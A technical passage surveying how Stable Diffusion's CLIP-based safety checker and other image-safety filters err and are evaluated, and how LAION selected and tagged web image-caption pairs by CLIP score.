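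Altering the stored vectors is unlikely to hide the concepts. Seputis and colleagues found that adding random noise, or storing the numbers less precisely, made Vec2Text less effective while keeping the vectors useful for search. But a filter works only if its vectors stay close to their original meaning, and in that case the right word will probably still score higher than any other candidate, even if it no longer scores exactly 1.

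Rando and colleagues' search works only on filters that store text vectors. LAION's classifier for sexual content has weights learned from labelled images, so it contains no hidden phrase for an auditor to find. An auditor has to run images through it to see what it responds to.

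## Measuring what the safety checker misses and wrongly blocks

The recovered word list shows which concepts Stable Diffusion's safety checker looks for, but not how often it detects them. The checker can make three kinds of mistakes: letting through harmful images that aren't sexual, missing sexual images that score below its thresholds, and blocking harmless images that score above them. A developer has to count these separately because they need different fixes. For example, changing a threshold won't help the checker catch violent images if none of its concepts covers violence.

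### Harmful images outside the list

The checker's concepts are all sexual, so violent images pass. Rando and colleagues found that it lets through images of starvation, severe injury and violence against children. The checker also doesn't restrict realistic pictures of real people in invented scenes, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time.

Whether an image that gets through counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the filter to block. A filter meant only for sexual content works as intended when it lets through a picture of a battlefield, but that picture is a miss if the developer's policy also covers violence.

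### One vector for the whole picture

The checker also misses sexual images. Rando and colleagues found it easy to bypass and attributed this to CLIP condensing a whole picture into one embedding. If a picture shows many things and only one of them is explicit, its embedding can be far from that of a word like "nudity".

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a picture's similarity to a concept were the average of what its parts would score alone, weighted by area. The explicit part scores 0.26, the rest scores 0.12, and the threshold is 0.19:

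| Explicit share of the picture | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.260 | Blocked |
| 60% | 0.204 | Blocked |
| 40% | 0.176 | Passes |
| 20% | 0.148 | Passes |

CLIP doesn't really average by area, and a person probably affects the embedding more than the sky behind them does. But a viewer will call a picture explicit if any noticeable part of it is. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 would catch the last picture in the table, but that is only 0.02 above the score of pictures with nothing explicit in them.

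### Harmless pictures that the checker blocks

Rando and colleagues found some false positives without searching for them systematically. They asked Stable Diffusion 15 times for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked eight of the images. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. They found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW", presumably because of the text that accompanied them on the web.

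The checker blocked eight of the 15 pictures of Trump, but 15 pictures are too few to measure the blocking rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 79%. If the researchers also made 15 pictures of each other subject, the true rate for any one of them could still be as high as 22%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. If Trump and one of the others had the same true rate, the probability that all eight blocks would fall on Trump's pictures is about 1 in 900. The test can't show how many other people the checker blocks this often, or whether it would block Trump in a suit.

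Some abstract images that the Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä shared also came close to the checker's concepts, including the special-care concepts for children. Examples like these and the dolphins that Boykis asked for show that the checker can flag a picture without a person in it. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people share the surprising cases.

The best source for how often the checker wrongly blocks images is *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), in which Leu, Nakashima and Garcia ran the checker and two other filters on harmless images only. The checker flagged 131 of 11,685 pictures without people, or 1.1%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.3%. A conventional neural network trained to recognise pornography flagged 10 of the same pictures, and LAION's classifier flagged one.

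LAION's classifier uses the same CLIP encoder as the checker, so the embeddings probably contain enough information to recognise these pictures as harmless. The checker seems to use that information badly by comparing the embeddings with a few words. But a filter can also avoid false positives by flagging very little, and Leu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no properly labelled set of explicit images.

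They then tested the filters on pictures of people. The checker's false-positive rate on about 11,600 MS-COCO photographs was similar to its rate on pictures without people, but it was substantially higher on about 11,100 images from Google's Conceptual Captions, a less curated collection from the web. All three filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, mostly in ordinary scenes such as playing sports or eating. Many of the few men they flagged had features associated with femininity. Maps of the pixels that contributed most to the wrong decisions highlighted women's faces for all three filters, so bare skin can't be the whole explanation.

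### How the checker scores on benchmarks

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the checker on real and AI-generated images. They searched LAION-5B for real images and Lexica, an online gallery, for generated ones, using 158 keywords for 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and another settled disagreements. They removed images they couldn't judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. Agreement on the labels was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

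They scored the checker on sexual images only, because it doesn't claim to cover the other ten categories. Their measure is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows the F1 scores for sexual content. NudeNet is an image classifier trained from scratch, and MultiHeaded is a classifier trained on the CLIP embeddings of 800 generated images. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are vision-language models, which take an image with written instructions and answer in text.

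| Filter | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's classifier | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The safety checker did impressively well on real images for a filter made from a handful of words, and only GPT-4V beat it. On generated images, which are the ones it has to screen, four of the other six filters did better.

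Qu and colleagues don't report precision and recall by category, so their F1 scores don't show how often the checker missed unsafe images or wrongly flagged others. A score of 0.727 could mean that it caught 57% of the sexual images with no false positives, or that it caught all of them but was wrong about 43% of the images it flagged. The first filter would miss too much for a children's app, and the second would block too many acceptable images for an illustrator. The safe images in this test came from searches for unsafe keywords, so they are harder to classify than the everyday pictures on which the checker had a false-positive rate of about 1%.

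To find out why scores fell on generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the mistakes of the checker, LAION's classifier and NudeNet by similarity. Many missed images showed nudity in an artistic style or were grids of four or nine small pictures. The missed grids are consistent with the problem of representing a whole picture with one vector. The researchers then added painterly effects and grid layouts to real unsafe images, and detection generally got worse as they strengthened either change. But this experiment used only 17 original images and didn't include the checker.

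Some of the artworks counted as misses may reflect disagreements about policy. Qu and colleagues counted a nude painting as unsafe if its content met their definition, but they acknowledge that this is an open question. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudity and found that gender and artistic style biased the classifiers' decisions.

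### How to test a filter like this

Somebody who has to judge a filter can't rely on these published scores, because they depend on the images and on the definition of unsafe. A useful test has five steps:

1. Write down the policy. It should say what the filter must block and settle hard cases such as nude paintings, medical photographs and swimwear. *No Safe Dose* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its researchers ran four safety classifiers on the same generated images, and the share rated unsafe in one set ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, because the classifiers differ in policy, coverage and strictness. All four still ranked the main sets in the same order, so such classifiers are more reliable for comparing image generators than for measuring how unsafe one of them is.

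2. Collect labelled images for every category in the policy. They should come from the generator that the filter will screen, and include harmless pictures that resemble prohibited ones. At least two people should label each image separately. If the filter catches all of 300 explicit images, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. Catching all of 30 only shows that it is probably below 10%.

3. Report misses and false positives separately for each category, and false positives for each group of people shown. Comparing groups takes many images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 harmless pictures of each group.

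4. Vary the threshold. For each image, the tester can save the largest margin by which it exceeds or falls short of any concept's threshold. A short program can then calculate the errors at every possible setting without running the filter again. The tester should choose the setting on one half of the images and report the errors on the other half, because the chosen setting will look better than it is on the images used to choose it.

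5. Publish the results, including known failures. Rando and colleagues recommend a regularly updated public analysis of a filter's limits and a contact for people who find new ones. The analysis should also list what nobody tested. Developers can't lawfully collect sexual images of children, so they can't measure directly how many the checker would miss, and the special-care concepts are no evidence that the number is low.

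The results also depend on who labels the images. Participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a project on image safety in the Global South, submitted generated images they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2, a recent moderation model, rated 55.5% of them as safe. By default, it checks only for violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, so the participants may have had a broader idea of harm. A developer who tested the model only against those three categories wouldn't notice the difference.

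### Adding an acceptable concept

The smallest repair keeps CLIP and adds a second phrase to each comparison. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *ESPRESSO*, compare each picture with an unacceptable concept such as "nudity" and with an acceptable one such as "clean". Their filter, Espresso, turns the two similarities into a probability:

p(unacceptable) = exp(sᵤ / τ) / [exp(sᵤ / τ) + exp(sₐ / τ)]

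Here sᵤ is the picture's similarity to the unacceptable concept, sₐ is its similarity to the acceptable one, and τ is CLIP's temperature of 1/100. Espresso blocks the picture if the unacceptable concept is more probable.

A picture might score 0.17 on "nudity" and 0.15 on "clean". With a threshold of 0.19, the safety checker would let it through. Espresso uses only the difference of 0.02, which gives the unacceptable concept a probability of 88%, so it blocks the picture. Espresso is therefore a zero-shot classifier with two captions and only has to rank their scores, which CLIP was trained to do. If a crowded scene lowers both similarities equally, the decision stays the same.

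Das and colleagues rejected "clothed" as the acceptable concept because it made the filter block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin. They also adjusted CLIP to move the acceptable and unacceptable concepts further apart, using ten prompts of each kind with one picture per prompt.

They compared Espresso with a trained classifier of the same design as MultiHeaded:

| Concept | Missed by classifier | Missed by Espresso | Wrongly blocked by classifier | Wrongly blocked by Espresso |
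|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing images | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful images | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% |

Espresso misses less than the classifier and was also harder to evade. Across five kinds of attack, it missed at most 40% of nude images, while the classifier missed up to 95%.

These results don't show how much better it is than the safety checker, which Das and colleagues left out because earlier research had found the trained classifier superior. The false-positive rates are also probably lower than they would be in practice, since the harmless pictures came from 200 everyday MS-COCO captions. Even on pictures like these, the 8% false-positive rate for violence would annoy users.

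### Checking parts of the picture separately

Rando and colleagues suggest two changes but tested neither. One is to divide each picture into segments and check every segment. This would address the problem of the single vector, because an explicit detail would fill most of its own segment. The other is to adjust CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding.

Checking segments would probably increase false positives. Suppose the checker examined ten segments of each picture and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless segments. If the mistakes were independent, it would block about 10% of harmless pictures. The real figure would be lower because segments of the same picture are similar. The developer would still have to set new thresholds for segments.

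NudeNet includes a detector that locates explicit areas of an image, but Qu and colleagues tested only its whole-image classifier. NudeNet's low scores in their table are therefore not evidence against checking regions.

### Training a classifier on labelled images

A trained classifier learns what to look for from examples, so its developer doesn't have to find the right words to describe it. The benchmark results suggest that the choice of examples matters more than their number. MultiHeaded learned from 800 generated images and beat the checker on generated sexual content, with an F1 of 0.815 against 0.727. LAION's classifier learned from about 242,000 examples from LAION-5B and scored 0.678.

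Trained classifiers often do worse on images from sources outside their training data. Qu and colleagues trained small classifiers on CLIP embeddings of 80% of their images and tested them on the remaining 20%, where their overall F1 was 0.859, better than GPT-4V's. On five outside datasets, their average F1 fell to 0.752, while GPT-4V averaged 0.830. The classifiers' lowest score was 0.365, on photographs that people had rated for morality. A developer who tests a classifier only on images from the same collection as its training data is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will work on other images.

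### Vision-language models with a written policy

A developer using a vision-language model can write the policy as ordinary instructions. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this approach because NudeNet and similar classifiers can't recognise categories such as propaganda. The paper gives Qwen3-VL-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, a list of ten categories and flags any image in which the model finds at least one.

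GPT-4V's results depend on the wording of its instructions. When Qu and colleagues asked it only whether an image was safe, its overall F1 was 0.61. Adding their definitions raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to disregard its own definition raised it to 0.71. At the time, checking 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. They also trained LLaVA, which is free, on their labelled images, and it averaged 0.836 on the outside datasets, about the same as GPT-4V.

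*SafeVision* (2025) allows a comparison of the two kinds of error. It presents a vision-language model of the same name and tests it alongside four others on a new set of images:

| Model | Harmful images rated safe | Safe images rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| LlavaGuard | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| InternVL2.5 | 65.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.8% | 23.0% |
| SafeVision | 10.7% | 2.0% |

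SafeVision has the best balance between missing harmful images and wrongly blocking safe ones, although its developers also built the test. A vision-language model isn't necessarily a good filter, since LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 are both specialised for safety, yet one missed nearly four times as many harmful images as the other.

Even newer models miss harm that their policies don't describe. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 500 generated images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures, and on 200 harmless images of the same formats. Without access to the prompts, five specialised filters caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it was hardly better than chance here.

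General-purpose models given a written policy did better. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 49.8% and GPT-5.4 caught 62.6%. Zhu and colleagues then split the policy into separate questions about whether the image contains relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, whether the image itself supports the harm, and whether some context makes it harmless. With these questions, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 80.4% and GPT-5.4 caught 90.8%, averaging 1.57 model calls per image.

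Neither model flagged any of the 200 harmless images, but with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could be about 1.5%. The same researchers defined the harm, built the test and wrote the questions, so the gain may be smaller on other people's images. Still, the models were unchanged, so the gain came entirely from a more precise policy.

It is unclear how many open image generators include any of these newer filters. Zhu and colleagues ran the filters separately on finished images, so their results don't measure adoption. Stable Diffusion 1 still loads the old checker by default and SDXL loads none, so a developer who wants a newer filter will probably have to add and test it.

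## Choosing training pairs by CLIP score

Stable Diffusion was trained on web images and captions that LAION had selected by their CLIP scores. LAION needed a filter because website owners write alt-text for screen readers and search engines, and often enter only a file name or a string of keywords. Nobody can check billions of such captions by hand. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), no public dataset was then large enough to train a model like CLIP from scratch. OpenAI had published CLIP but not its 400 million training pairs, so LAION used CLIP to assemble a substitute for them.

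### LAION-400M

LAION started from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. A program reads Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page, and takes every image tag that has an alt-text. This is much faster than reading the whole pages.
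2. It downloads the images and drops any pair whose text is shorter than five characters or whose image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes.
3. It drops pairs whose link and text are both already in the dataset, along with links that have failed to load before.
4. CLIP ViT-B/32 embeds each image and its alt-text, and the program drops pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3.
5. Further checks on the embeddings tag sexual images and drop those that might be illegal.

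This left 413 million pairs. Many duplicates remained, because the third step removes a pair only if both the image's web address and its caption match those of an earlier pair.

LAION chose 0.3 by trying several thresholds and having people judge how well the texts matched the images. Schuhmann writes that 0.28 and 0.29 also looked acceptable in many cases, but that the team chose the more conservative value. They then labelled 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset and found three bad captions, or 0.09%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

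That is an excellent result, but it can't establish that 0.3 was the right threshold. The team checked only pairs that had passed, so the figure doesn't measure how many good pairs the filter threw away. A threshold of 0.35 would probably have produced a much smaller dataset that also had very few bad captions.

The work needed little hardware for a dataset of this size. LAION could add up to 25 million pairs a day with 100 single-core machines downloading images and one computer with a consumer graphics card running CLIP. At that speed, 413 million pairs would take 17 days.

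### LAION-5B

For its next dataset, LAION added other languages and lowered the threshold. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, first used a language detector to sort every alt-text into English, other languages, or no clear language. Texts with no clear language were often names of products or places. OpenAI's CLIP was trained for English, so the team scored the two non-English groups with a multilingual version.

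| Language of the caption | Encoder | Threshold | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| Over 100 other languages | Multilingual CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 2.26 billion |
| None detected | Multilingual CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 1.27 billion |

The filter reduced about 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs, or roughly one in nine. The English threshold of 0.28 was among the values LAION had considered acceptable but rejected a year earlier. The lower threshold for other languages, 0.26, may not be more lenient, because a different text encoder can produce scores on a different scale.

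Schuhmann and colleagues used the small ViT-B/32 because OpenAI hadn't released its larger models when they began. They expected ViT-L/14 to let through fewer mismatched pairs and discard fewer good ones. In *DataComp*, the two encoders gave nearly equal results, which suggests that the larger one would have helped little.

LAION publishes the link, caption and CLIP score of every pair, but not the images. Anyone can therefore apply a stricter threshold to LAION-5B later, but not a looser one, because LAION didn't save the rejected pairs. Outsiders also can't inspect what the filter removed.

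Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. Developers still used it widely. In April 2023, *ANNOUNCING DATACOMP* (Ilharco, 2023) listed Stable Diffusion, OpenCLIP and OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, among the models that depended on it.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

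DataComp, the benchmark Ilharco was announcing, keeps a fixed share of its pool instead of using a fixed threshold. Its researchers found about 88 billion possible pairs in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. After removing unsafe content and images that nearly matched their test images, they randomly selected 12.8 billion pairs to form CommonPool. They published it without filtering by CLIP score so that others could compare ways of selecting from it.

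The shares of CommonPool that different thresholds keep are useful to anyone who sets one:

| Share of pairs kept | Threshold with ViT-B/32 | Threshold with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |
| 3% | 0.358 | 0.334 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 40% | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

According to this table, LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 would keep a fifth of CommonPool, and LAION-5B's threshold of 0.28 would keep about 30%. LAION's English dataset also requires an English caption, and only about 10% of the pool meets both conditions, so the language requirement removes about two-thirds of the pairs that pass the 0.28 threshold.

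(The list of thresholds in *DataComp* has an error that could confuse somebody who wants to reproduce this. For English captions scored with ViT-B/32, it gives 7.4% for a threshold of 0.28 and 10.2% for 0.30. A lower threshold can't keep fewer pairs, and the main results show LAION's rule keeping 130 million of 1.28 billion, or 10.2%, so the two figures are evidently swapped.)

A fixed threshold suited LAION because many machines were crawling at once, and each could accept or reject a pair immediately without knowing other pairs' scores. To keep a fixed share of the pairs, a developer first has to score the whole pool, or at least a random sample of it.

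The two methods also give different results when sources differ in quality. On average, pairs from the stock-photo company Shutterstock score 0.314 with ViT-B/32, while pairs from YFCC15M, a set of Flickr photos with text written by their users, score 0.262. A threshold of 0.28 would probably keep most of the Shutterstock pairs and reject most of the Flickr pairs. Keeping the top 30% of each source would take the same proportion from both, but the weakest Flickr pairs kept would score lower than many of the Shutterstock pairs discarded. Keeping the top 30% of the two sources combined would favour Shutterstock, much as the threshold does.

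With a fixed share, the developer knows the size of the dataset in advance, but the filter keeps 30% of the pool even if only 5% of the captions are any good.

### How models trained on LAION's data performed

Schuhmann and colleagues tested their data by training new CLIP models on it and comparing them with OpenAI's. The main test was ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. ImageNet-Sketch uses drawings of the same categories. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took in their own homes for the test. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly:

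| Model | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.3 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 62.9 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B-en | 65.7 | 52.9 | 48.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.6 | 59.6 | 69.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B-en | 75.2 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

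The small model did about as well when trained on LAION-400M as on OpenAI's data, and was much better at recognising sketches. The large model trained on LAION-400M scored 2.8 points lower on ImageNet and 9.1 points lower on ObjectNet than the one trained on OpenAI's data.

Longer training probably did as much as more data to close the gap for the large model. *DataComp* reports that after 13 billion training examples, counting repeats, ViT-L/14 reached 73.1% on ImageNet with LAION-2B-en and 72.8% with LAION-400M. After 34 billion examples, Schuhmann and colleagues got 75.4% and 73.9%. So the larger dataset added about 0.3 points in the shorter training and 1.5 in the longer one.

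These experiments show that a CLIP-filtered crawl of the web can replace OpenAI's private data for many purposes. Nobody trained a model on LAION's unfiltered pairs, so the experiments can't show how much the filter contributed. OpenAI also collected its data by a different method, so the weak ObjectNet results could come from the filter, the choice of websites or the captions.

### CLIP scores against simpler rules

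DataComp compares ways of choosing training pairs. At each of four pool sizes, participants select pairs from the same pool, train the same model with the same settings, and run the same 38 tests. The number of training examples is also fixed, so training on a smaller dataset repeats each pair more often. The smallest pool has 12.8 million pairs, and training takes four hours on one graphics card. The largest has 12.8 billion, and training takes 81 hours on 512 cards.

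The simple rules in the next table require an English caption of more than two words and five characters, and an image that isn't too small or too elongated. LAION's rule requires an English caption and a ViT-B/32 score of at least 0.28. The average is over all 38 tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't try the simple rules on the largest pool.

| Selection | Share kept | ImageNet, pool of 1.28 billion | Average, pool of 1.28 billion | ImageNet, pool of 12.8 billion | Average, pool of 12.8 billion |
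|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 45.9% | 0.437 | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| Simple rules | 23% | 51.6% | 0.458 | – | – |
| LAION's rule | 10% | 55.3% | 0.501 | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 30% | 57.8% | 0.529 | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Top 30%, ImageNet-like images only | 11% | 63.1% | 0.537 | 79.2% | 0.663 |

On the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, selecting by CLIP score improved ImageNet accuracy by 11.9 points over no filter, about twice as much as the simple rules did. The smaller size of the selection can't explain this, because training on random subsets of the pool never improved performance, and training on very small ones reduced it sharply. The ranking of the methods also changed little when the researchers trained a different type of network.

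The benefit was much smaller at the largest scale, where filtering by CLIP score added 4.1 points on ImageNet and 0.029 to the average. This may be partly because a large model trained on billions of pairs can learn despite many bad captions. A filter that helps a small model a lot may not help a large one as much.

DataComp also applied LAION's rule to CommonPool and compared the result with an equally large sample of LAION's data. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3% with CommonPool and 55.7% with LAION, so DataComp's findings about filtering probably apply to LAION's datasets too.

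### How strict the cut should be

Raising the threshold removes mismatched captions, but it also removes good pairs that happen to score low. Because the amount of training is fixed, training then repeats the remaining pairs more often. It uses each pair about three times with the top 30% and ten times with the top 10%. In DataComp's tests, keeping about 30% was the best compromise.

That percentage depends on how long the training lasts. The researchers repeated some experiments with ten times as many training steps, so a model using the top 30% saw each pair about 33 times. These are the averages over the 38 tests:

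| Selection | Pool of 12.8 million, scored with ViT-L/14 | Pool of 128 million, scored with ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.196 | 0.383 |
| Top 75% | 0.191 | 0.411 |
| Top 50% | 0.203 | 0.433 |
| Top 40% | 0.207 | 0.442 |
| Top 30% | 0.188 | 0.430 |

Keeping 40% of pairs now worked best for both pools, and on the smaller pool the usual 30% did worse than no filter. The differences on that pool are small, and with ViT-B/32 scores the top 30% still beat no filter there, by 0.205 to 0.196. But the direction is plausible, because a model learns less from seeing a pair for the thirtieth time than from seeing a new one with a slightly worse caption. A developer who plans to train for a long time should test a looser cut before settling on 30%.

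A very high score might also be a bad sign, for example if a picture consists mostly of its own caption in large letters. The researchers tried removing the top 1%, 2% or 5% of pairs and keeping the rest of the top 30%. This raised average accuracy by at most 0.5 points on the smallest pool and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the next smallest, so there's little reason to do it routinely.

### What counts as quality

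People who build datasets often call high-scoring pairs "high quality", although the score measures only how well the picture and caption match according to one encoder. The score may favour captions that name things for sale, as most did in a random sample of ten pairs that passed DataComp's 30% cut. The items included a Porsche, a tripod, a pair of shorts and a video game. These captions are more useful than "IMG_2187.jpg", which accompanied a picture of a bicycle in the unfiltered pool. But the filter doesn't remove every file name, and one of the ten captions consists of a German file name and the website it came from.

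High average scores don't guarantee good training data either. The researchers trained models on five million pairs from each of four collections:

| Source | Average ViT-B/32 score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 0.314 | 21.0% |
| CC12M | 0.306 | 27.8% |
| RedCaps | 0.281 | 26.8% |
| YFCC15M | 0.262 | 22.6% |

CC12M contains alt-text from the web, and RedCaps contains captions from Reddit. Shutterstock had the best-matching captions, but training on it produced the worst ImageNet accuracy. It beat YFCC15M when the test included variants of ImageNet such as sketches, so the ranking depends on the test. Four collections are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the score doesn't measure something important, perhaps the variety of the images.

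The evidence for filtering by CLIP score comes mainly from classification. Of DataComp's 38 tests, 35 involve classifying images and three involve matching images with texts. On the matching tests, models trained on the top 30% of the largest pool averaged 0.588, worse than the 0.620 from LAION's stricter English-only rule, possibly because the captions in those tests are in English. None of the 38 tests involves generating images, although LAION's selection was later used to train Stable Diffusion. A caption that helps a model classify an object may not be detailed enough to teach another model to draw it.

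The best selection in the comparison was tailored more closely to classification. The researchers sorted the pool's images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP embeddings and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. From those groups, they kept only the pairs in the top 30% by CLIP score. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs. A ViT-L/14 trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model trained with the same amount of computation.

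Some of that gain comes from choosing data that resembles the test. The gain is still legitimate, because the researchers removed near-copies of the test images and the average over all 38 tests also rose. But someone building a model to recognise X-rays or illustrate children's books has less reason to prefer ImageNet-like pictures, and should measure quality on their own task.

Average accuracy can also rise while the gap between groups grows. Dollar Street, one of the 38 tests, contains photographs of household items from homes with very different incomes. Models with higher overall accuracy had a larger gap between their average accuracy and their accuracy on the worst group, which corresponded to poorer households. This pattern didn't appear on GeoDE, which is used to compare regions of the world.

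### Whether developers still use the method

Selecting the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score has become a common baseline for newer methods. DatologyAI, which sells data selection, calls removing exact duplicates and then keeping the top 30% "industry-standard" in its *Technical Deep-Dive*. The company has an interest in this description because it presents its own product as an improvement on the standard. The product combines several kinds of filter with synthetic data and comes in separate versions for classification and retrieval, which fits DataComp's finding that no single selection was best at both.

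Another approach is to replace bad captions, which could keep good images that a CLIP-score filter would discard. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) combines pairs selected by their ViT-L/14 score with captions written by BLIP2, a model that describes images.

Training only on machine-written captions seems to hurt performance, at least on classification. In *DataComp*, a model trained on LAION-COCO, which has 600 million LAION images with synthetic captions, reached 35.5% on ImageNet. A model trained for equally long on LAION-2B, with its original web captions, reached 58.5%. The two were much closer on the matching tests, where the LAION-COCO model scored 0.494 and the LAION-2B model 0.525.

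It is unclear how many dataset builders still rely on CLIP scores in 2026. Companies rarely publish how they choose their training data, and a method's popularity as a baseline doesn't show that anyone uses it for their final dataset. Older selections still affect models, because every model trained on LAION-5B learned only from pairs that scored at least 0.28 or 0.26 in 2021 and early 2022.

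## Tagging and removing sexual and illegal images in datasets

Explicit pictures with accurate captions can pass a CLIP-score filter, so LAION built separate filters for sexual and illegal images. It tagged most sexual images but left them in its datasets so that users could decide whether to train on them. It tried to delete any that might show child sexual abuse. In December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B after an audit at Stanford University found that the dataset still contained more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse.

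### Category words in LAION-400M

For its first dataset, LAION reused the ViT-B/32 embeddings that it had already computed for the CLIP scores. In the procedure that Schuhmann describes, a program compares each image with a list of category words. Some are neutral, such as "selfie" and "landscape", and others are sexual. The two categories most similar to the image determine its tag:

| Two best matches | Tag |
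|---|---|
| Both sexual | NSFW |
| One sexual, one neutral | UNSURE |
| Both neutral | UNLIKELY |

The program then checks the images tagged NSFW or UNSURE for signs of a minor. It deletes an image if the caption contains a word related to children or teenagers, or if either of the image's two best matches from a second list of categories describes minors. A similar check deletes images associated with animals.

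LAION's rule only ranks the categories, so it needs no thresholds, unlike Stable Diffusion's safety checker. But the result depends on which neutral categories are on the list. Suppose a beach photograph scores 0.24 on "landscape", 0.20 on a sexual category and 0.19 on "selfie". It is tagged UNSURE. If LAION added the category "swimwear" and the photograph scored 0.22 on it, the tag would change to UNLIKELY, even though the score on the sexual category would still be 0.20.

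The rule for illegal images has a more serious weakness. The program deletes an image only if it detects both sexual content and a minor. If it tags an illegal image as UNLIKELY, it never checks for a minor, and the image stays in the dataset.

### LAION's check of 3,456 samples

LAION's team labelled 3,456 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the automatic tags:

| | Tagged as sexual | Not tagged |
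|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 4 | 8 |
| Not sexual | 73 | 3,371 |

Only 4 of the 77 tagged images were sexual, a precision of 5%. The tags caught 4 of the 12 sexual images, a recall of 33%. With only 12 cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, and even at 65% the tags would miss about a third of sexual images.

The tags were correct for 97.7% of the sample. A program that tagged no image as sexual would have been correct for 99.7%, because only 0.3% of the images were sexual.

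Schuhmann calls the tagging conservative, meaning that it accepts more false positives to get fewer false negatives. It did produce false positives, but it still missed twice as many sexual images as it caught. He also argues that the errors aren't an issue because sexual images make up less than 1% of the dataset. But 8 misses in a sample of 3,456 correspond to nearly a million untagged sexual images in the full dataset of 413 million pairs, or between 0.4 and 1.9 million allowing for sampling error.

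This check can't measure how well LAION removed illegal images, because the team sampled only the images left after the deletions. It is also unclear whether they counted UNSURE as a sexual tag. If they didn't, the program examined more images for signs of a minor than the 77 tags suggest, and the first step may have missed fewer than two-thirds of the sexual images.

### p_unsafe and Q16 in LAION-5B

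For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues used two classifiers that work on CLIP embeddings. One detects sexual content and produces the p_unsafe score. The other, Q16, detects a broader range of inappropriate content, including harm, exploitation and degradation.

They used both classifiers only to tag images, and deleted only those that a separate CLIP-based filter identified as illegal. They kept the rest so that other researchers could study how to clean a dataset and users could decide what to exclude for their own task. They also warned users not to rely on the tags to create a safe, "production-ready" subset.

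LAION tags an image as unsafe if its p_unsafe score is above 0.5. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets*, reports that 2.9% of the English image-text pairs, 3.3% of those in other languages and 3% of those with no clear language were tagged as unsafe. In total, about 175 million images got the tag.

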